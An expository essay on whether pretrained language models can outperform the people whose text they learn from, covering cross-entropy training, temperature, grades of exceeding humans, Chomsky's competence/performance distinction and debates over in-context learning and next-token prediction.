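# What a pretrained language model imitates, and whether it can exceed the people it learned from

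## How language models are pretrained and what exceeding a demonstrator means

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of existing text, much of it written by people. This stage is called pretraining. Finished systems often do better than the people behind their data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can talk equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, which few if any of the people who wrote its training text could do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that one might expect a model to equal an expert at most, because people answer questions or play games with some goal, while the model is trained only to match their output.

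### Next-token prediction

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and the like. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

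Training compares these forecasts with existing text. The penalty for each forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss. If the training text continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44 ≈ 0.82; if it continues with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53. The training program averages over a long run of tokens, nudges the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this with more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the answer. The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or correctly spelled, so if a writer got a date wrong, the model is trained to predict the wrong date.

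To generate text, software samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The network first gives each token a score (1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 in the textbook example), and the software divides these scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between the scores, and temperatures above 1 narrow them. In the example, the probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1, where the scores are unchanged, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, from 0.27 to 0.23. Temperature changes the output without changing the model's weights, so a claim that a model does or does not outdo its sources is incomplete without the temperature.

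A model with no training beyond this stage is called a pretrained model, or base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages, instruction tuning and preference alignment. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with suitable responses, again using cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two continuations is better, and training moves the model towards the kind they preferred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports pretraining followed by post-training to turn the model into an assistant. It lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, so "text written by people" only approximately describes what a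 current model learns from.

A commercial assistant is therefore a poor test case for the question of imitation. If it beats people at something, that ability may come from a later stage of training in which it was not imitating anyone. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model already has its specialized knowledge and abilities from cross-entropy training, and they leave out post-training.

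### Imitation learning and its expected ceiling

Engineers trained machines by example well before large language models existed, in fields such as robotics and self-driving cars. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as a setting in which an agent learns how to act by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert. In the simplest version, behavioral cloning, the designer collects pairs of situations and expert actions and fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) classes next-token prediction as a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In this framing, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes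 the training corpus as a collection of expert demonstrations of human behavior. A demonstrator is a person or system whose output a model learns to predict.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that people are often confused about how an agent that merely mimics an expert could ever match or outperform that expert. They answer that such an agent is generally not designed to, with exceptions that add a mechanism to correct a demonstrator's poor choices. They say imitation is usually valuable because a trained imitator can act when no human is available, and can run much faster than a slow algorithm that served as the expert. Their answer describes what designers aim for and does not prove a limit. Their survey also says that an imitator can scale to problems far larger than its expert could practically handle, which is already a way of exceeding the expert.

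An imitator can also fall short of its demonstrator because its errors compound. A car trained on a good driver's steering might make a small error that puts it in a situation for which it has no examples. It then makes more errors and drifts off the road. The same can happen to a language model, because in training it always sees the true preceding text, while in use it continues its own output, mistakes included. According to Sriraman and colleagues, researchers long believed that the shortfall of behavioral cloning grows with the square of the length of the task. More recent theory has shown that with the right loss function the shortfall need not depend on length, provided the demonstrations are clean and the model can represent the expert.

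Ordinary text does not meet the first condition, and it also departs from the survey's definition. No single expert wrote it. Abreu and colleagues stress that training fits a language model to a group whose members have their own abilities and biases, rather than to an individual. Many of those members are not proficient at what they write about, and even the proficient ones make mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues model these mistakes with a "noisy expert", who at each step acts as a clean expert would with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. The learner sees only the noisy behavior but is judged against the clean expert. The cases they have in mind include human typos and inconsistencies. When demonstrations contain noise, "as good as the expert" can mean as good as the noisy expert or as good as the clean one, and a learner that matched the clean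 expert would outperform the noisy one it observed. Linguists make a related distinction between competence, a speaker's idealized knowledge of the language, and performance, what speakers actually say and write.

### Four grades of exceeding people

"Better than people" is just as loose a phrase. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four grades. Each takes the model's squared error, averaged over a set of questions, and requires it to be no larger than some human figure:

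- weak: the average person's error, found by scoring everyone separately and averaging the scores;
- medium: the error of the averaged answer, found by pooling everyone's answers to each question and scoring the result;
- strong: the error of the best single person over the whole set;
- super-strong: the error of whoever comes closest on each question, which may be a different person every time.

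Suppose that three people, invented for the purpose, guess three dates.

| Question | True year | Ann | Ben | Cara | Averaged answer | Closest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth of Mozart | 1756 | 1757 | 1760 | 1763 | 1760 | 1757 |
| Opening of the Suez Canal | 1869 | 1861 | 1870 | 1870 | 1867 | 1870 |
| First ascent of Everest | 1953 | 1958 | 1946 | 1952 | 1952 | 1952 |
| Mean squared error | | 30 | 22 | 17 | 7 | 1 |

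Cara, for example, is out by 7, 1 and 1 years, so her error is (49 + 1 + 1)/3 = 17. The average person's error is the mean of 30, 22 and 17, which is 23. A model with an error of 20 on these questions reaches only the weak grade. With an error of 10, it also beats Cara, the best of the three, but the averaged answer is still more accurate. With an error of 5, it beats the averaged answer too. It needs an error of 1 or less to reach the super-strong grade.

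Some of the grades imply others. The average person's error minus the averaged answer's error equals the spread of the individual answers around their mean (here 23 − 7 = 16). A spread cannot be negative, so the averaged answer's error never exceeds the average person's, and a model that reaches the medium grade has also reached the weak one. A model that matches the closest person on every question has also matched the best single person, and therefore the average person.

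The medium and strong grades have no fixed order, as Cunningham notes. In the table, the group's averaged answer has an error of 7, well below the best member's 17. If Cara had dated Mozart's birth to 1757, Cara's error would drop to 1 and the averaged answer's only to 3, putting the best member ahead of the group. Averaging works well when people err in different directions, and badly when one person knows the answers and the others pull the mean away from them.

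The label "super-strong" slightly overstates the achievement when answers are numbers, because a model can sometimes earn it just by averaging people's answers. If three people miss a date by +4, −2 and −2 years, their average is exactly right, while the closest of them is two years off. Cunningham's claim that this grade requires more than cancelling noise and combining people's specialties is therefore not always true for numerical answers. The claim is safer for answers that cannot be averaged, such as a name or a chess move, because pooling them means taking a majority vote, and the winning answer is always one that somebody gave.

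Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for a model whose average score on some test distribution is higher than that of the best single expert in its training data. Abreu and colleagues adopt the same definition. It matches Cunningham's strong grade, except that it requires a strict win and counts reward instead of error. How hard transcendence is to achieve depends heavily on the test. On questions that mix cryptography, law and Russian novels, no individual does well throughout, so a model that gives a decent specialist's answer in each field will meet the definition. On cryptography alone, it has to beat the best cryptographer among its demonstrators. On a single question, the strong and super-strong grades are the same. Breadth of knowledge helps a model reach the strong grade but not the super-strong one, so the breadth of the test matters when interpreting a claim that a model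 has outdone every person it learned from.

All four grades also apply only when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people think, such as when Mozart was born. Cunningham points out that for other tasks, human judgment is the standard. A sentence means what people generally take it to mean, and in content moderation the correct ruling is often the majority vote of paid raters. A model can agree with that majority more reliably than any one rater does, but it cannot do better than the majority. Even when the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion, a model graded against human labels is marked wrong if it is right and the labelers are wrong.

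### Predicting text and doing what the text is about

The grades concern the tasks that people write about, such as dating events. Predicting the text itself is a different skill. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, object to comparing models with people only on tasks like question answering or coding, because pretraining does not directly train for either. They measure next-token prediction in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is how often the token a predictor rates most likely is the one that comes next. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the predictor is choosing among. Perplexity is hard to measure in people because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word.

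Being good at predicting text doesn't necessarily make a model good at answering correctly, or the reverse. Suppose a model has seen so much of Ben's writing that it puts nearly all its probability on "1760" whenever Ben is about to give the year of Mozart's birth. The model predicts Ben better than his friends could, and its loss is very low, but the answer sampled from it will almost always be four years off, like Ben's. A music historian knows the right year but would still be poor at guessing which word a stranger will write next.

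Predicting a text sometimes takes more skill at the subject than writing it did. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter essay, gives the hypothetical example of doctors who write up cases of a new disease they do not understand. They only have to record that a patient with a cough later ran a fever, but a reader would need something like a theory of the disease to predict that line reliably. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the page picked two primes and multiplied them. A predictor working from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers.

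In a comment under the same post, Yudkowsky says he is arguing against the inference that training an AI to imitate human text cannot make it any smarter than the text. Examples like the primes refute that inference, at least as an argument about what the training task demands, but they do not show what a model will learn. One commenter objected that knowing what a loss function would reward tells us very little about what a particular system, with its own limits, will do. Yudkowsky's own example supports this objection, since he says in the post that GPT is obviously not going to succeed with primes of any significant size.

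## The linguists' distinction between competence and performance

Whether a model can do better than the people who wrote its training text depends partly on how closely that text reflects what those people know. Linguists face a similar problem, because they have to infer what people know from what they say. Their standard terms, "competence" and "performance", come from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965).

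### Knowledge of a language and its use

Chomsky defines competence as a speaker-hearer's knowledge of their language, and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". He says linguistic theory is mainly about competence. To isolate it, he imagines an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a completely uniform speech community and knows its language perfectly. This person is unaffected by the limited memory, distraction, wandering attention and errors, whether "random or characteristic", that affect real speakers. Because of these, a recording of natural speech contains false starts, broken rules and changes of plan mid-sentence.

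Suppose someone says, "The key to the cabinets are on the table." The subject is "key", so standard English requires "is". The speaker almost certainly knows this, since they wouldn't say "The key are on the table" and would probably correct the sentence if they heard a recording of it. They said "are" because of the plural noun just before the verb, "cabinets", which linguists call an attractor. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2021) points out that people regularly make agreement errors. In Chomsky's terms, this is an error of performance, and the speaker's competence still includes the right rule.

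People also know more of their language than they use. "The key that the guard that the tourists trusted lost is on the table" follows the rules of English. It means that the tourists trusted the guard, the guard lost the key, and the key is on the table. Hardly anyone would say it, and most readers have to read it twice. Chomsky calls sentences like this grammatical but not acceptable. He attributes the difficulty to the limits of memory, which make clauses nested inside one another hard to keep track of.

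Competence in this sense is largely unconscious. Most speakers cannot state the rules they follow, and Chomsky warns that what they report about them may be wrong. A linguist therefore has to infer the rules from performance, as do a child learning the language and a language model in pretraining. Linguists also rely on native speakers' judgments of which sentences sound right, which ordinary text seldom contains. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that facts about competence could not be extracted from data "by inductive procedures of any known sort", but he did not prove that no such procedure could exist.

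### Three gaps between knowledge and training text

Chomsky's ideal speaker never makes slips and lives among people who all speak the same way. Training text differs from a speaker's knowledge of the language because it contains slips, mixes the usage of people who speak differently, and is only a small selection from everything that people say and write.

People make errors when they speak, and they rarely or never say many of the sentences that their knowledge of the language permits. Even a complete record of everything one person said would include errors like "The key to the cabinets are", with nothing to show that the speaker would correct them. The same record would contain almost no deeply nested clauses, although the speaker's rules permit them. A learner therefore has to work out which sentences are correct without relying only on which ones occur.

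There is also a gap between one speaker and a whole population. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language. They define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them (dialect), in what social setting (register) and when (period). English as a whole is a variety, as are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women and, at the narrowest, one person's language. A corpus is a sample from such a population. On this account, a model represents whatever variety its corpus represents, even if nobody has identified that variety and the sample is poor.

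Pooling speakers combines conflicting rules, so the consistency of a single speaker is lost. "The team are winning" is ordinary British English but sounds wrong to most Americans, so a plural verb after a singular noun may be a mistake by one writer but correct in another's dialect. A model can partly distinguish these cases by using earlier text, such as British spellings, as evidence of who is writing. The writers of a corpus also differ in knowledge and skill, so pooling loses consistency there too. Grieve and colleagues add that a model will tend to process a group's language less accurately when the corpus contains little of it. Always choosing the most likely word can make this worse, because it removes rare errors but can also remove forms that are correct in a minority dialect.

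The last gap is between all language use and the part that people write down, edit and keep. Most conversation leaves no record. Writers leave out their ums and can reread a sentence before anyone else sees it, and an editor may change "are" to "is" before publication. *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* (Dupre, 2021) observes that written language usually follows stable conventions more closely than speech does. Online text, though, has deviations of its own. Editing therefore moves a text's grammar back towards competence, but it does much less to correct mistakes that the writer and editor share, such as a wrong date they both believe.

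Selection also adds material that has no counterpart in conversation. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) mentions encyclopedia articles, books, web pages and large amounts of computer code. Selection removes the setting in which people normally learn to speak, where others respond to children and talk to them about things they can see. Linzen and Baroni compare training a model to learning a language by reading entire libraries alone in a dark room.

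### Dupre's argument

Dupre, a philosopher, uses Chomsky's distinction to argue that language models are unlikely to tell linguists much about competence. The argument is aimed at a particular hope. Linguists disagree, for instance, about whether "Mikhail wants to read" and "Mikhail seems to read" result from the same underlying operation. Mikhail does both the wanting and the reading in one sentence, but only the reading in the other. If a network can use such sentences as well as people do, researchers might look inside it, see whether it treats the two alike, and take the answer as evidence about the human mind. Dupre's reasons for doubting this inference run as follows:

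1. Theoretical linguists want to describe the rules in speakers' heads. These rules generate a set of mental structures, C. Linguists are looking for the rules that people actually have, and another set of rules with the same results will not do.
2. Developers train a language model on text, which is observable performance. At best, the model learns some function that generates P, the set of acceptable strings of words.
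3. Learning to generate P reveals the rules behind C only if the two are closely related. People usually assume that they are, on the grounds that performance is competence plus some noise, such as ums, repeated words and mumbling. Neural networks are good at filtering out noise.
4. Performance also departs from competence in ways that are not noise.
5. A model's success with P therefore gives little reason to think that it has found the rules behind C.

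Dupre's argument depends mostly on the claim that the departures are not just noise, which Dupre supports in two ways. One is that other mental systems may add patterns to what people say. "Ouch" and "hello", for example, do not combine with other words as grammar would lead one to expect. Dupre suggests that speakers may also learn some whole sentence patterns as exceptions, such as "Alejandro said what?" or the dropped subject in "Saw Marcel at the shops earlier." A network trained on text would treat these patterns as part of the grammar, while a linguist might do better to leave them out.

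The other is that turning a mental structure into words may destroy information. According to mainstream generative theory, the tradition Chomsky founded, the structure behind "The team that the millionaire bought lost" contains "the team" twice, once as what lost and once as what the millionaire bought. Speakers pronounce it only once. If much of the structure disappears in this way, the simplest method of producing the right words may look nothing like the method people use. Linguists try to overcome this problem with evidence from other languages, brain research and the mistakes children make. A model trained to predict text lacks most of that evidence and can do its task without it. Dupre borrows an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers to bushes clipped into the same elephant shape, with different arrangements of branches inside.

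Dupre concludes that if mainstream generative theory is right about the distance between competence and performance, language models will probably not reveal competence. Dupre sees no particular reason to expect a network to arrive at the human rules, but doesn't rule it out.

The argument also doesn't imply that a model must repeat people's slips. P is the set of acceptable strings, which excludes "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and Dupre grants for the sake of argument that a model might learn P so well that it never produces an unacceptable sentence. Such a model would write more correctly than the people it learned from. It might do so differently from people, which matters to a psychologist but not to someone who only scores the output.

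### Replies to Dupre

The simplest reply is to deny that there is such a large gap between the surface of language and the structures behind it, and Millière points out that many linguistic theories do not assume one. Linzen and Baroni describe some of these theories as treating grammar like a toolbox of tricks picked up during evolution. On such a view, people would differ from language models mainly in having more and better tricks, and a model trained on performance might reveal something about competence. Dupre acknowledges that the size of the gap is highly controversial, but notes that even linguists who hold these theories generally accept some version of the distinction between competence and performance, because everyone agrees that people sometimes say things that break their own rules.

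Generative linguists have justified a sharp distinction between competence and performance partly by claiming that nobody could learn grammar from exposure to language alone. Millière replies that if language models do learn it that way, this reason for believing in a large gap is weaker. Children learn rules from imperfect use, but generative linguists credit them with inborn knowledge of what a grammar can be like, whereas nobody designs such knowledge into a language model.

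Large models learn from hundreds of billions to trillions of words, four to five orders of magnitude more than a child hears, so their success doesn't show what a child could learn. Experiments with less text come closer to a child's experience. Linzen and Baroni give ten million words a year as an upper estimate of what children hear, and in one study that Millière reviews, models learned most of the tested features of syntax and meaning from 10 to 100 million words. Other results are less favorable, including a negative one on how models form yes/no questions. Linzen and Baroni also warn against treating a network as a blank slate. Any finite body of text fits infinitely many possible rules, so the design of the network must already favor some of them. A model's success therefore shows only that text combined with that design is enough.

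The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a learner can recover many grammatical regularities from text that contains errors. It does not establish that the learner represents them as people do, which Dupre disputes.

Part of the disagreement is about what language models are supposed to model. They are an imperfect fit even for human performance. Millière notes that large models such as GPT-4 hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, whereas people do, so a less fluent model might resemble people more. Post-training may account for some of GPT-4's clean grammar. Psychologists also measure how long people spend reading each word, because unexpected words slow readers down. A small version of GPT-2 predicted these reading times better than the much larger GPT-3, even though GPT-3 is better at predicting the words themselves.

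Millière reports a different proposal, made by Blank in 2023, to treat language models as simplified descriptions of the neural processes that carry out the computations behind competence. Studies in which a model's internal activity helps predict brain responses to language lend this some support. The proposal does not directly contradict Dupre, who is concerned with a more abstract description of what speakers know and leaves open that neural networks could help explain how the brain implements that knowledge.

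### Why the noise assumption matters beyond grammar

Learning what people know by imitating what they produce requires an assumption about how their errors arise. Suppose 90% of writers put "is" after "The key to the cabinets" and 10% slip and write "are". A well-trained model gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 1, its output contains the slip as often as human writing does. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which cuts "are" to about 1%. Near temperature 0, the slip disappears. The model then writes as these people would if they never slipped, so it has recovered what they know from their flawed output.

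Suppose a popular film set a battle in the wrong year, and 70% of the people who write about the battle repeat the film's date. The model assigns the wrong year a probability of 70%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 84%, and near 0 the model gives the wrong year every time. More text of the same kind won't help, because the additional writers saw the same film. Even if archival records in the corpus contain the right date, the model will still learn to predict the film's date wherever writers tend to repeat it.

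The difference is whether the errors are independent. When people make mistakes for unrelated reasons, their wrong answers tend to scatter, and the right answer is the most common one if enough of them know it, whereas mistakes with a common cause concentrate on the same wrong answer. Agreement slips fall somewhere in between. They are what Chomsky called characteristic errors, since attractors lead different speakers to the same wrong verb, but the correct verb is still the most likely one wherever most writers get it right. A systematic error prevents this kind of recovery only where it is more common than the right answer.

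Grammar is a favorable case here because the speakers' own rules set the standard, and a whole community can hardly be mistaken about those rules, though it can easily be mistaken about what happened in a battle. The same question arises for moral judgment, where some proposals for aligning AI assume that researchers can separate what people value from the mistakes they make.

### Competence and performance in models

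Researchers also disagree about whether a model can have competence that its output fails to show. For human speakers, the distinction depends partly on their ability to correct errors. Given more time, a speaker notices that "are" should have been "is". The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's behavior, by contrast, directly reflects its competence, and that more time or resources would not help it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, take Katzir to mean that a model's network and the preceding text completely determine its probabilities for the next word, so it has no better answer that more time could bring out.

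The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance in both. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), illustrates the point with a child who fails a test because of how the question is worded. A base model may likewise fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the incorrect one.

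Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, redefine performance and competence so that the terms can apply to machines without assuming human-like knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions are broader than Chomsky's, since they cover arithmetic as well as grammar. A student who cheats can succeed without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily accept that language models can succeed without competence but mostly ignore that they can also fail despite having it.

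They describe several ways in which a model's output can hide what it is able to do. One of these directly challenges Katzir's claim about time and resources. Writing out intermediate steps first lets many models solve problems they would otherwise fail. In an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering, extra repetitions had a similar effect. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model's weights were the same throughout.

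Conflicting processes within a network can also hide an ability. Linzen and Baroni describe an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues on agreement in a recurrent network, an older design than today's language models, trained only to predict the next word. By switching off its units one at a time, the researchers found two that track whether the subject is singular or plural, connected to a circuit that follows the structure of the sentence. Other units ignore structure and track the nearest noun. In "The kid that the parents of our neighbor like is tall", the structural circuit is already in use matching "kid" to "is", so agreement for "like" depends on the distance-based units, which can wrongly match it to the singular "neighbor". The network has a structural rule for agreement, but the rule does not always determine the output. Millière considers this kind of competition one of the closest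 parallels to the human distinction.

Such findings do not rebut Dupre's argument, because the two sides set different standards for competence. Dupre asks whether a model has the same rules as people, while Millière and Rathkopf ask whether it has a general method that works on new cases. They would not call a system competent at addition if it looked up memorized sums, but they would if it added by a reliable method, even one no human uses. Their test is more useful for deciding whether an imitator can outdo its sources, since a model can get an answer right without reaching it the way a person would.

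Hu and Levy propose looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of words. Its performance is then how it responds when someone asks it a question. To test whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". One can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next, but then the model must also interpret a question about language and report an answer, which is a separate skill.

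They compared the two methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), and distinguishing "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The answers agreed less with the probabilities as the questions became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. The experiment is less informative about pretraining, because five of the six models had received further training on instructions or human feedback. Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples, though these might have improved the answers.

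Hu and Levy's proposal is hard to reconcile with Chomsky's original definition. Suppose a tenth of writers mistakenly follow "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A base model that gives "are" a probability of 0.1 there is predicting human writing accurately. Hu and Levy would count that probability as part of the model's competence, whereas Chomsky would exclude the slip from the writers' competence. String probabilities may show what a model has learned, but much of that is how people perform, and linguists dispute whether anyone can use those probabilities to separate grammatical sentences from merely likely ones.

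## What the training objective rewards

Suppose again that a tenth of writers put "are" after "The key to the cabinets". A model gets the lowest average loss at that point by giving "are" a probability of exactly 0.1, so a model with better grammar does worse. If it gives "is" 0.99 and "are" 0.01, it gains slightly in the nine cases out of ten where the writer got the verb right, since its loss is then 0.01 instead of 0.11. In the tenth case its loss is 4.61 instead of 2.30. Its average loss is 0.47, against 0.33 for the model that matches the writers. A model that gave "are" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss the first time a writer used it.

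### Entropy and divergence

The same holds at every point in a text. Let p(w) be how often the word w follows the text so far, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The first term of the sum is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next word is even to someone who knows all the frequencies. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same. In the example, 0.47 = 0.33 + 0.14. Training can reduce only the divergence, because entropy is a property of the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses.

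*Learning to vary* (2025) gives a sense of how large the entropy can be. It lists 35 answers from a group of 39 people who were asked for the next word after "There are now rumblings that". "Are" appears six times, "can" appears four times, and eleven words appear only once. If real text continued in these proportions, the entropy would be about 4 bits, the same as for a draw from 15 or 16 equally likely words, and the best possible guesser would be right 17% of the time.

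*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that you cannot tell from a model's loss on a word how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. One way to estimate the entropy is to take the lowest loss that any of a large set of models achieves. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) does this and gets about 0.71 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. This is an upper estimate, because even the best model has some divergence left.

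The equation does not single out any one author. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara, who dated three events in the earlier example, wrote equal shares of a corpus. If a prompt asks for the year of Mozart's birth and gives no clue to who is answering, the ideal model (the one with zero divergence) assigns a probability of one third to each of their answers, 1757, 1760 and 1763. At temperature 1 it therefore answers like one of the three picked at random, and its expected squared error over the three questions is 23, the same as the average person's. Perfect imitation of this kind reaches only the weak grade of beating people.

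### Context as evidence about the writer

The frequencies in p depend on all the text so far, and more text usually makes the next word easier to predict. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) illustrates this with a line from a geometry proof in which the name of a point is missing. A mathematician can tell that the gap needs a point, but not which one from the paragraph alone. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is.

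Earlier text also contains clues about who is writing. Suppose half of a corpus comes from careful writers, who spell a difficult word correctly 99% of the time, and half from careless writers, who do so 80% of the time. Before any clue appears, the ideal model gives the correct spelling a probability of (0.99 + 0.80)/2 = 0.895. If the writer then misspells a difficult word, the chance that they are careless rises from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%, because careless writers make 20 times as many mistakes. For the next difficult word, the probability of the correct spelling falls to 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.81.

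| Difficult words so far | Chance that the writer is careful | Chance that the next one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 89.5% |
| One correct | 55% | 90.5% |
| Ten correct | 89% | 97.0% |
| One wrong | 5% | 80.9% |
| One wrong, then ten correct | 30% | 85.6% |

With enough text, the ideal model comes very close to matching one of the two writers, but it never matches either exactly. After a single mistake, it takes about 14 correct words in a row to bring the odds back to even. At a temperature near 0, the model spells the word correctly either way, because even careless writers usually do. If careless writers were wrong more than half the time, a visible mistake could switch the model's top choice to the wrong spelling. Real models only approximate the ideal, and how they react to mistakes in a prompt has to be tested by experiment, as discussed later.

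Some researchers explain in-context learning in the same way. This is the ability of a base model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", for instance, GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that governs which words follow which. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

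p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The hidden concept takes the place of the careful or careless writer. Each example in the prompt reduces the weight of the wrong concepts relative to the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the model's top answer becomes the best available, provided that the concepts are sufficiently distinct and the model fits its training distribution exactly. The proof has to account for how prompts differ from ordinary documents, which do not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better when the examples were longer or there were more of them. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The theory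 does not explain this difference because it covers only the training distribution.

Researchers still assume a hidden context, for example in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), but real models follow the Bayesian rule imperfectly. Someone who updates by that rule cannot expect their forecast to rise or fall on average. In the two-writer example, the forecast of 89.5% will become 90.5% if the next word is correct and 80.9% if it is wrong, and the average, weighted by the chance of each, is again 89.5%. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), other researchers found that language models violate this requirement, known as the martingale property, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their finding counts against an exact match but is compatible with the looser claim that a prompt moves the model's predictions towards the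 kind of document the prompt resembles.

Some writers on AI safety describe a base model as a simulator. They compare the model to the laws of physics, the characters whose words it produces to objects moving under those laws, and the prompt to the starting conditions. The same model can produce the words of a chess master or a poor speller, and it can write the lines of someone with a goal without having that goal itself. If this is right, a base model has no single level of skill. It may give a weak student's answer to a prompt that reads like a weak student's work, even if it gives a better answer under another prompt.

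### Prediction as a harder task than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky rejects both "imitator" and "simulator" because he thinks they understate what the training task demands. Predicting the nonsense words a person will make up is harder than making them up, because the person can say anything, while the predictor has to work out which words that person will choose. Predicting mistakes is likewise harder than making them. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to foresee their errors and perform them on stage, which does not show that she is equally prone to error.

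Text can be harder to predict than to write for two main reasons. First, authors often get facts from the world. The doctors in the earlier example wrote up a disease they did not understand, and a reporter can describe events that nobody could have forecast. Second, some computations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Besides the product of two primes, Yudkowsky mentions hashes, which are short codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into it. A web page that lists each hash before its text is therefore easy to produce but almost impossible to predict.

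The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has remarked that a model able to predict the murderer's name in a detective story must have worked it out from the evidence. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the story's writer never had to do this, because a writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

Yudkowsky's strongest claim is that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Commenters replied that being human has no upper limit of difficulty either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, a theory of the brain on which people also learn by constantly predicting what they will sense next, and nobody does that perfectly. A reviewer of the post concluded that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that human ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly.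 The weaker claim is true, and it is enough to show that the objective does not cap ability at the human level.

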